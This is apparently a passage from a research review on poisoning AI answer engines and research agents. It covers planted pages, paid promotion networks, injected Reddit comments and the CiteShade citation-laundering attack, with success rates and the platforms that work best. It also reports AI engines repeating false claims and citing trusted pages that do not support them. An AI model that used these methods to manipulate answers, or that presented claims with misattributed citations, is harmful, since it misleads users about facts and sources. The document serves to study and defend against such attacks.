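Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026, *SAGEO Arena*) tested how rewriting a page affects whether an AI model reads and cites it, using a simulated search engine with 171,003 web documents. They took pages that had reached the model, rewrote the body text in ten different ways and ran the search again. On average, 16% of the pages dropped out of the top ten that the model reads, and the share that it cited fell from 50% to 47%. Some rewrites replaced words that people search for, such as "sleeping", with words they don't, such as "somnolence". Rewriting the titles, summaries and headings instead of the body text made the search more likely to find the pages, but 17% still dropped out of the top ten.

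These losses probably make GEO look worse than it is. Every page started in the top ten, so it could drop out but couldn't enter. The search also matched exact words. With a search by meaning, which is closer to how ChatGPT seems to work, rewriting the body text reduced a page's chance of reaching the top 20 by 2%, compared with 9% with the exact-word search.

### Which methods work and which are detectable

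*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on the same task. (It is unrelated to the set of questions with the same name in the 2023 paper.) A language model read a list of up to ten items, mostly products, and ranked them. The researchers then changed one item's description and had the model rank the list again. They did this for 729 items, with each list in ten different orders.

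The methods need different levels of access to the ranking model. StealthRank and two similar methods use the model's internals to calculate a string of text to add to the description. TAP has a second model suggest additions, tests them on the ranking model and builds on the best ones. The simplest methods rewrite the description in a fixed style without access to the ranking model. The table converts the average gains into places in a ten-item list.

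| Method | Places gained | Moved to first place | Flagged by AI judge | Flagged by keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama model suggesting | 1.6 | 24% | 60% | 44% |
| TAP, Qwen model suggesting | 1.6 | 22% | 22% | 43% |
| All rewriting styles combined | 1.1 | 22% | 31% | 74% |
| Added quotations | 0.9 | 15% | 76% | 40% |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 10% | 74% | 19% |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 | 9% | 10% | 31% |
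| StealthRank | 0.3 | 10% | 100% | 54% |

The calculated strings did worst, even though they need the most access. The attacker prepared them without knowing the ranking model's prompt, and they didn't carry over well to a different prompt. They were also easy to catch because they read like garbled text. The other edits were more predictable than the original descriptions, so a filter that looks for unnatural text would miss them.

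The AI judge looked for content meant to influence a ranking. Each filter wrongly flagged about 6% of the original descriptions. Together, the filters cut the gain from every rewriting style to less than half a place, but TAP with the Qwen model still gained 0.7 places. None of the methods was designed to evade the judge, so a determined attacker might do better.

Published gains are hard to compare across studies. When Nimase and colleagues rescored the same StealthRank texts under their own procedure, the average gain was a fifth of that computed with the method's own software. They also used small ranking models, and these models read every item on the list, so the study didn't test retrieval.

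Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested current engines on real web pages in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, one original and five rewritten by different methods. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price. One method, CORE, revises text in response to a model's rankings. Its version came first for 66% to 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Claude, which received the text directly, ranked the CORE version last on average.

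But the researchers gave the engines the page addresses, so the pages didn't have to rank in the search results. CORE had also used feedback from ChatGPT in its final rounds. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of answer engines, found no significant ranking gains from GEO rewrites and a persistent preference for well-known brands. Both results could be right if wording matters mainly when products are otherwise equal, as they were in Kong and colleagues' comparison.

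Kong and colleagues also used an AI system to check the numbers in the rewritten descriptions against the product specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics, but only 6 of the other 320. The added figures made the products look better documented, but the specifications didn't support them.

### Being believed over other pages

Earlier work suggested that relevance affects models' answers much more than style does. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested which paragraphs swayed models' answers. Readability and variety of vocabulary didn't predict which paragraphs won, but similarity to the question did for every model except GPT-4. In the tests by Nimase and colleagues, however, quotations and statistics moved products up the list. They point out that the earlier study used contested questions, so the difference in task may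 explain the conflict.

The publisher's name can also matter. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, organisation or place. The tables differed in one detail, and each named a different fictional source. The models generally favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

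This preference reversed when the social media user's table appeared twice. All the models then favoured it over the government's, even if both copies came from the same account. Naming two accounts above a single copy had little effect, so the models were evidently responding to the repeated text and not to the number of people behind it. An attacker who can't publish on a government website could therefore try publishing the same claim several times. The experiment only shows a tendency, though, because the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning or searching further.

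When Chen and Koudas tested the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini on product recommendations, publisher names influenced the rankings less than brand names did. Revealing publisher names changed the rankings only 1.3 and 1.6 times as much, respectively, as rerunning the same prompt did. Revealing brand names changed them 2.1 and 3.3 times as much.

### When research agents read planted documents

The most direct evidence on whether AI systems accept false claims comes from tests of deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. One was that a chemistry program had a new feature that solved the user's problem, but no such feature existed.

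An AI model then wrote papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts supporting each conclusion and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low authority. The researchers kept only the 5,933 documents that five other models or copies, all with access to search, unanimously classified as misleading.

Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They added the documents to the pool that the systems searched, not to the public web. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, but had to supply the documents through its feature for local sources. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it.

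None of the open-source systems' reports adopted the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. Adoption peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was slightly lower with five. Gemini was more sensitive to the number of documents, with adoption rising from 27% with one to 54% with three. The table shows the results with up to three documents.

| Planted documents | Open-source systems (average of six set-ups) | Gemini Deep Research |
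|---|---|---|
| Papers, high-authority source | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers, medium-authority source | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers, low-authority source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blogs, high-authority source | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles, high-authority source | 44.0% | 34% |
| Posts, high-authority source | 37.5% | 28% |

The researchers told the model that wrote the documents to keep writing quality the same at every level of authority and to change only the apparent publisher. The drop from 61.0% to 46.2% is therefore fairly good evidence that a respectable name is persuasive by itself. The larger drop from papers to posts is harder to interpret. Posts were shorter and less detailed, so the systems may have been responding to the amount of apparent evidence rather than to the academic format.

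A document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Adoption was 66.2% when the planted documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. ChatGPT, by contrast, mostly cites its top results. The difference may be that a research agent reads the whole list, while ChatGPT cited only about three of the 26 pages it consulted. Timing mattered much more than position. Adoption was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared just before the system wrote its report. The research the system did after the first search seems to have displaced some of the false claims, but an attacker on the open web can't normally choose when the documents appear.

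The results can also be split into the two conditions from *PoisonedRAG*, retrieving a planted document and adopting its conclusion. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a planted document in 94% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 81% of those, or 76% overall. WebThinker retrieved one in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76% of those, or 55% overall. Most of the difference came from retrieval, since the two systems were almost equally likely to adopt the false conclusion once they had retrieved a planted document.

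All three language models were among the five that had classified every document as misleading, so they could recognise the falsehoods when asked to check, but they often didn't while writing a report. Telling DeerFlow to verify its evidence, adding an agent to check the finished report, or doing both lowered adoption from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model and the defence.

Some of the false conclusions were about things that don't exist, so the systems may have found little that contradicted them. Planted pages probably work best on such topics. Chen and Koudas found a similar pattern for obscure companies. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a little-known software vendor, the odds that its answer also named the vendor were about 40 times higher. For large internet providers, which the model already had information about, the odds were only about four times higher.

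### Being cited

A model can read a page without citing it. ChatGPT often consulted Reddit threads, for example, but was much less likely to cite them than other pages of equal rank. The order in which a model reads its sources can also affect which ones it cites. In a controlled test, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such difference. The attacker controls neither the order nor the final choice of links, and the model may credit the planted claim to a different source.

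Citation counts show which kinds of publisher give an attacker the best opportunity. In September 2025, Mochizuki and colleagues asked three engines about political parties in Japan and the United States. The parties' own websites received 61% to 63% of citations in Japan but only 27% to 44% in the US. Low-barrier sites received about 30% of citations in Gemini's answers about the US, although the paper's summary doesn't limit the figure to those answers. For OpenAI's model, the figure was 7% in Japan and at most 8% in the US.

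In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in May 2026 with different questions and a newer Gemini model. OpenAI's GPT-5 now cited almost no low-barrier sites, but these sites still received 13% of Gemini's citations in the US and 17% in Japan. Claude relied mostly on medium-barrier sites in the US (59%).

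How often the models cited a party's own websites depended heavily on the party. For questions about the Republican Party, which was in power, its own sites received only about 1% of Claude's and Gemini's citations and 10% of GPT-5's. For questions about the other US parties, the parties' own sites received 87% of GPT-5's citations. The researchers suggest that the large amount of other material about a ruling party crowds out its own pages. These counts show where an attacker has an opportunity, but the researchers didn't test any attacks.

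The pattern differs for commercial questions. In the home internet data, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. But *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that ChatGPT strongly favoured independent coverage over brands' own pages, so the sources an engine favours seem to vary with the market or change over time.

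A preference for official websites protects readers only if the subject has a genuine one. If an attacker invents a company or an event, the attacker's website becomes the official source.

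## Tests and campaigns against live answer engines

Most tests of source poisoning on live answer engines use an invented subject, such as a contest, a gadget or a scientific technique. An invented name is easy to trace, because an answer that repeats it almost certainly got it from the planted pages. It is also unlikely to mislead anyone outside the test. Researchers and journalists have got answer engines to repeat such inventions within days, sometimes hours. It is harder to say how well the same methods work on real subjects, or how much damage people have done by using them for gain.

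### Invented events and products

Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes the test with the invented hot-dog championship, which took about 20 minutes to set up. Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating its ranking, though the trick did not work on Claude. On 24 February 2026, The Donut's newsletter item *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* reported that it still worked on AI Overviews.

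Germain told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that the idea came from a tip that people were already doing this all over the internet. Lily Ray, a search-marketing specialist, had run a similar test with a made-up Google update. According to Bernstein (2026), Ray spread the story through a handful of AI-generated posts, and AI Overviews and Perplexity repeated it as established fact within 24 hours. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray wondered whether an established website had an advantage in such tests. Germain's result suggests that a website doesn't need many visitors for such a test to work.

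China Central Television staged a larger demonstration for its consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026. An industry insider used GEO software, bought on a Chinese shopping site, to promote a fictitious fitness wristband called the Apollo-9. The insider generated more than ten fake articles, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), and gave the wristband impossible specifications. The material included reviews by fictional customers and praise from fictional experts. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that one popular chatbot was recommending the Apollo-9 within hours and that several platforms were doing so three days later. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that two models listed it prominently.

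This result is more worrying than Germain's because the insider asked the chatbots to recommend smart health bracelets, a category full of real products, without naming the Apollo-9. Hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, so Germain had almost no competition. But the television demonstration shows the answers that worked and gives no success rate.

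Chatbots later identified the Apollo-9 as the fake product from the broadcast, apparently because news coverage had become the main material about it. This protected people only from the Apollo-9, and a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili repeated the trick the next day with a different invented product.

Chatbots described bixonimania, an invented illness, as real even though one of the papers about it stated that "this entire paper is made up". ThePrint reports that by mid-April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini was telling users to see an ophthalmologist. Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, the kind of exact figure that readers find persuasive.

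### A made-up concept on ten engines

The most systematic live test is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University. The researchers first recorded which websites ten Chinese and American answer engines cited. For every engine, at least six of the ten most-cited websites let ordinary users publish. In April 2026 the researchers posted 27 articles on nine such platforms, covering an invented concept, an opinion on an existing subject and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They asked all ten engines about the topics every day for a week.

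| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages look high because they leave out engines that never cited an article on the topic, and count the others only from the day of their first citation. The researchers collected 1,004 answers over the week. If these were split evenly among the topics, about 39% of all answers about the concept cited an article on it, compared with 5% for the opinion and 9% for the product.

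An engine can cite an article without adopting its claims. After Perplexity first cited articles on the concept, it cited them in 37% of its answers but never repeated a planted detail. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, repeated a planted detail in 66% of its answers. DeepSeek never cited the articles.

Liu and colleagues then tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, with three posts each. For nine of them, at least one answer cited a planted post or repeated a planted detail. Across all 2,100 answers, 32% cited a planted post and 29% repeated a planted detail. The concept's success was therefore not just luck, despite the weak results for the opinion and the product.

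Competition from other pages may explain the difference. People had already written a lot about the subject of the opinion. Nobody had written about the invented product, but the researchers asked for comparisons and buying advice, which could have brought in pages about real products. If so, a topic's exposure depends on the question as well as on whether the thing exists. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause because the topics differed in several ways.

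The choice of website mattered a great deal. In all five comparisons of matched articles, the one on a frequently cited platform appeared in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited platforms appeared only after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. Self-hosted sites can sometimes work, however, since one page on a personal website was enough for Germain.

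The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days. Citations of the opinion articles had disappeared by the next day, but Doubao was still citing the articles on the invented concept when the test ended, four days after the deletion.

### One page on an empty topic

A data void is a subject on which little or no reliable material exists online. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues created 56 data voids and published a single web page about each. One page claimed that small aircraft are always red and tied the claim to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. Others gave new meanings to old legal terms or described harmless conspiracies. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 answers 25 days after publishing the pages.

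| Where the page was | Pages | Answers in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Website more than six years old | 20 | 56% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 21 | 29% |
| New website, not submitted | 15 | 0% |

Planted pages appeared in 31% of answers. That figure includes answers that expressed doubt about the page and a few that only listed it as a source. About 22% of all answers used or cited a planted page with no warning, which is a better estimate of how often a reader would be misled. The unsubmitted websites failed completely, which suggests that an attacker can't just publish on a new website and wait.

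Sceptical questions did little to keep the planted pages out of answers, but they did make warnings more common. The pages appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When an answer used or cited a planted page, it included a warning 41% of the time if the question was sceptical and 16% if it was neutral.

Claims attached to recent events did best. Guerra and colleagues suggest that engines may favour new pages, and that a real event gives the search something to find. Loaded questions about conspiracies did worst, possibly because they made the models more cautious. The experiment can't confirm either explanation. The page features that GEO guides recommend made no detectable difference, but only ten pages lacked them, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

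### Comments on popular pages

An attacker could add text to a page that engines already use instead of trying to get a new page noticed. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated this attack on three open-source research agents by intercepting their search results, without posting anything online. When a search returned a chosen page that the public can edit or comment on, often a Reddit thread, their software added about 13 words to the page's extract in the results. One addition praised Sol Azteca, a fictitious Mexican restaurant near Austin. An agent then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

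The researchers used 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Between 22% and 37% of reports mentioned the invented name, depending on the agent. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, because it counts only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. Agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance service more readily than an invented cryptocurrency.

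Many pages already cover these subjects, so the results suggest that an attack can work outside data voids. But the simulation gave the attacker an important advantage, because the added text always appeared in the extract. A real search engine might extract a different part of the page, and moderators might delete the comment first. In a harder version, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, altering up to three threads per subject. The invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports.

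The headline of 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* overstates the experiment's findings, since the researchers didn't attack any commercial engine. Commercial systems probably differ in how exposed they are. On the same questions, 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports were to pages with user-generated content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research.

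After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already attempting the attack, and the moderators changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. The agent mentioned a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

### Campaigns for paying clients in China

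In China, companies openly sell placement in AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote PedoSAT, an imaging technique the researchers had made up. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

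Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, followed a similar operation on a much larger scale. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They examined 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and estimated that these accounts had published 466,357 promotional articles. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili they had a median of nine followers. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists of products grew from 16% of the promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

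In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. All nine cited the network's articles. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20% if it includes copies on other websites and any page that names the client. The true share is probably between the two, since the broader count includes genuine coverage.

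A slogan can spread from the articles into an answer. When the researchers asked Baidu's Wenxin assistant to rank road-bike brands, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client of the network, which had published 1,185 articles naming the brand since June 2024. Of the 98 references behind the answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. A reader who saw many sources agreeing would have had little reason to suspect that one operation was promoting the brand.

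The network's effect on recommendations in general is much less clear. Eight of the engines named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%. Some clients might have been named even without the articles, and the researchers couldn't check this. They also modelled their questions on the network's titles, so the figures of 4.5% to 20% don't apply to Chinese or American AI answers in general.

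Paid promotion isn't necessarily false. The researchers could identify who published an article, but not whether its claims were true. Most of the network's work was for ordinary goods and services, though 17% of the articles for lesser-known clients promoted health products and 14% promoted financial services, where bad advice can be harmful. Even so, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the television investigation found companies mass-producing promotional articles to influence AI answers, and that the broadcast prompted official warnings.

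While mapping the network, Tang and colleagues also found accounts that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They judged that these belonged to a different operation and left them out, so their results don't show whether answer engines repeat the hotline numbers. A false phone number could do more direct harm than a flattering review, because a customer who calls it may reach a scammer.

### Competition from other sources

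A lack of competing sources may also explain why chatbots sometimes cite Kremlin-linked disinformation websites, such as those of the Pravda network. Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and others that attributes these citations to data voids, meaning that the websites appear when someone asks about a claim that reliable publishers haven't covered. Some people suspect instead that the websites' operators have published so many articles that engines can't avoid them.

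Both explanations could be partly right. Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles on each of six invented topics, all on the same Chinese platform. The topic with one article got 24 citations and the topic with 20 got 128, so publishing more seems to help even in a data void, though with diminishing returns. But each topic had a different number of articles, so some of the increase may have come from the topics themselves. The difference between the explanations matters because a reliable page about the claim could fill a data void, as news coverage did for the Apollo-9, but might do less against a flood of articles.

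Nobody has yet cleanly measured the effect of competition from other pages. Guerra and colleagues didn't compare data voids with well-covered subjects, but they did attach one of their 56 claims to a heavily reported story, the Epstein files. The planted page appeared in only one of nine answers (11%) for that claim, a sample too small to give more than a hint.

Tests with invented names also can't show whether an engine would choose a lie over a well-documented truth. Critics raised this objection to a test by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which used an invented brand called Xarumei. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* explains that the brand had no history or outside recognition, so an engine had no basis for favoring its official website over conflicting stories on Reddit or Medium.

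The existing evidence still suggests that competing sources make an attack harder without ruling it out. On subjects with few other sources, a single page can be enough, as it was for Germain and for many of the topics that Guerra and colleagues invented. Where real alternatives exist, the apparent successes involved more than ten articles for the Apollo-9 and more than a thousand for the road-bike brand. Simulated additions to popular pages needed far less text, but nobody has shown that such additions work as well on a live commercial engine.

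### Evidence of harm

Very little of this research measures harm. Liu and colleagues counted citations and repeated details, and Tang and colleagues counted how often answers named a client, not how many people bought its products. To establish harm, an investigator would have to link a planted page to an answer, the answer to someone's decision, and the decision to a loss.

The $1.3 million romance scam alleged by the FBI comes closest to a documented case of harm, but it's hard to say how much of the loss was due to the AI answers, since such a scam also depends on what the scammer tells the victim. The shortage of documented cases doesn't show that harm is rare, because people who buy a poor product or call a fake phone number may never learn that someone planted the page behind the answer.

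## How a false claim is credited to a trusted source

In citation laundering, an answer engine credits a false claim to a page the reader already trusts. If the engine cited the planted page instead, a cautious reader could see that the claim came from an unknown website. Even without an attacker, answer engines often cite respectable pages for things those pages don't contain, and citation laundering exploits the same weakness.

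### Wrong citations without an attacker

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting an excerpt into Google brought up the original article among the first three results, but the AI tools tended to give wrong answers when they should have declined to answer. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other websites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

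Later audits check whether the cited page backs the claim. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions, collected in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's. These figures include answers that gave no sources, a problem mainly with Gemini.

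Some of the errors looked like laundering. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it cited doesn't. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called links that don't support the text "ceremonial citations". But the questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have encouraged them to name it.

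Broken or invented links are now rare in the strongest models' answers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made this worse: as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed this check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, nearly all the cited papers existed, but 15.9% of the citations to those papers didn't support the claim (10.6% according to a second AI judge).

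Audits of Google's AI Overviews have produced widely different results. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the test Oumi ran for The New York Times. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026.

| Audit | Questions | Items checked | Share that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
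| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 98,020 claims | 89% |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | 4,876 claims | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | 12,175 statements | About 57% |

The subject doesn't explain the gap, since health was the best category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with 95% of claims supported. But their questions were trending searches, while the health questions used by Agnoli and colleagues averaged 44 words and came from a benchmark for medical chatbots. The audits also applied different standards. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview backed it, Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to that claim, and Oumi checked only the passage that Google's link highlighted.

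The measured rate of support also depends on the software that does the checking. Agnoli and colleagues' checker accepted 54% of a sample of 100 statements, but people accepted 67%, so the researchers raised their overall estimate from 47% to 57%, with a range of 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported, but that figure would fall to about 5% if the social media pages their software couldn't read supported every claim they might have supported. The reported decline in support between Google's Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 models is also less certain than it looked in the newspaper, because Webb's comparison rests on only 158 searches.

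Agnoli and colleagues used AI to grade the medical advice in the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The grades had essentially no correlation (0.01) with how well the cited pages supported the text, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible reason is that the model writes much of the answer from its training and the system then finds pages to go with it. The researchers couldn't test this, and outdated or poor cited pages could produce the same result.

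### How a model produces a citation marker

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to see what leads a model to begin a citation marker. They gave it a question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and one document, which contained the answer in one run and was about something else in the other. The model usually added a citation only when the document contained the answer, as its instructions required.

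The researchers then copied the model's internal activity from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how far each change moved the model towards starting a citation marker rather than ending the sentence. This identifies the parts of the model that cause it to cite.

The process seems to begin with matching names, when the model links "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question early in its processing. Changing the internal activity at that word in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question's text was the same in both runs. Many other components then contribute. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore most of it.

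Making the model components that promote citation 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed how often the answers were right. A model's citations can therefore change without its answers changing.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues and may cite through a process separate from the one that produces the answer. The evidence for matching names is good, at least in this model. The evidence for a separate process is weaker, because they didn't trace how the model found the answer. They also didn't test a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. That would have shown whether a matching name is enough to attract a citation, which is roughly what citation laundering needs.

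### Citations attached after the answer

A model can also generate an answer first and then find a passage to cite for it, which researchers call post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced a test for this, in which the researchers added words from a model's answer to a different document and asked the question again. If the model then cited that document, they took this as a sign that it was matching words rather than citing the document its answer came from.

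Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and better controls. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

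This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model never cited the altered passage for that claim, so the words caused the change. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained to search, using rewards for correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original, and the third slightly more often. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to cite the passage it used.

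Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which is more than their test shows. It measures how easily a citation moves, but not how often the original one was wrong. The model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. The copied words also made the cartoon summary seem a little more relevant, since it now mentioned both Ledger and the Joker.

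Information about a source, as well as its text, can influence whether a model cites it. Guo cites a 2025 study by Abolghasemi and others in which labels such as a document's authorship changed the rate at which models cited it by several percentage points. An attacker could try to exploit any of these cues.

### How CiteShade works

Guo's attack, CiteShade, combines a false answer with a misdirected citation. The attacker picks a question, a false answer and a trusted page to which the answer will be credited. The attacker controls one of the three sources that the model reads and leaves the other two unchanged. One of those two is the trusted page, which contains evidence for the correct answer but none for the false one.

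In one example, the question identifies an actor by several of his films, and the correct answer is Ryan Phillippe. The attacker's page looks like an ordinary encyclopedia article about one of the films. It lists real cast members but adds Colin Farrell, with invented details about his career. It ends by repeating the false answer next to the label of the trusted page. If the attack succeeds, the AI's answer names Farrell and cites the trusted page.

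The attack must meet the retrieval and generation conditions that Zou and colleagues set for source poisoning, but here the model can also see evidence for the correct answer. Guo adds a citation condition, which requires the model to cite the trusted page for the false answer.

The generation and citation conditions can conflict, because a detailed, convincing article makes the false answer more likely but also gives the model a good reason to cite the article itself. Guo therefore used a separate method for each. An AI model wrote several articles for each question, and Guo kept the first one that made the target model give the false answer, which took about three attempts. Guo used the repeated label and the order of the sources to steer the citation. The article contains no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would not detect it.

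### Measuring which source shaped the answer

To find out which source influenced an answer, Guo removes one source at a time and measures how much the model's predictions change. The influence of source $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $S$ is the full set of sources, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Guo sums it over the whole answer, excluding the citation markers.

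Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with all its sources gives Farrell a 90% chance and Phillippe 10%. Without the attacker's page, the chances are 10% and 90%, so that page's influence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

If removing the trusted page changes the original chances only to 85% and 15%, its influence is about 0.01. The attacker's page did more to determine the answer, even if the model cited the trusted page.

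Guo also uses a narrower measure, which looks only at the false answer, $y^*$:

$$\Delta_i^{y^*} = \ln p(y^* \mid Q, S) - \ln p(y^* \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\}).$$

It is positive when removing the source makes the false answer less likely. (The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed, but describes it correctly in words.)

Guo counts a case as nominal laundering if the model gives the false answer and cites the trusted page, which doesn't support that answer. The case also counts as causal laundering if, by the broader measure, the attacker's page influenced the answer more than any other source did.

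### Results on the reference model

Guo developed the attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, using 100 questions that require combining text and tables. The model gave the chosen false answer to 1% of them without an attack and 68% with one. Nominal laundering rose from 0% to 13%, and causal laundering reached 5%. With only 100 questions, the true rates could plausibly be 8% to 21% for nominal laundering and 2% to 11% for causal laundering. The model was also weak, answering only 46% of the questions correctly without an attack.

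Getting the model to give the false answer was much easier than controlling which page it cited. The article alone produced the false answer 55% of the time, but the model gave that answer and also cited the trusted page in only 1% of cases. Adding the repeated label raised false answers to 62% and citations of the trusted page from 13% to 14%. The full attack, which also put the trusted page second, raised citations of that page to 25%.

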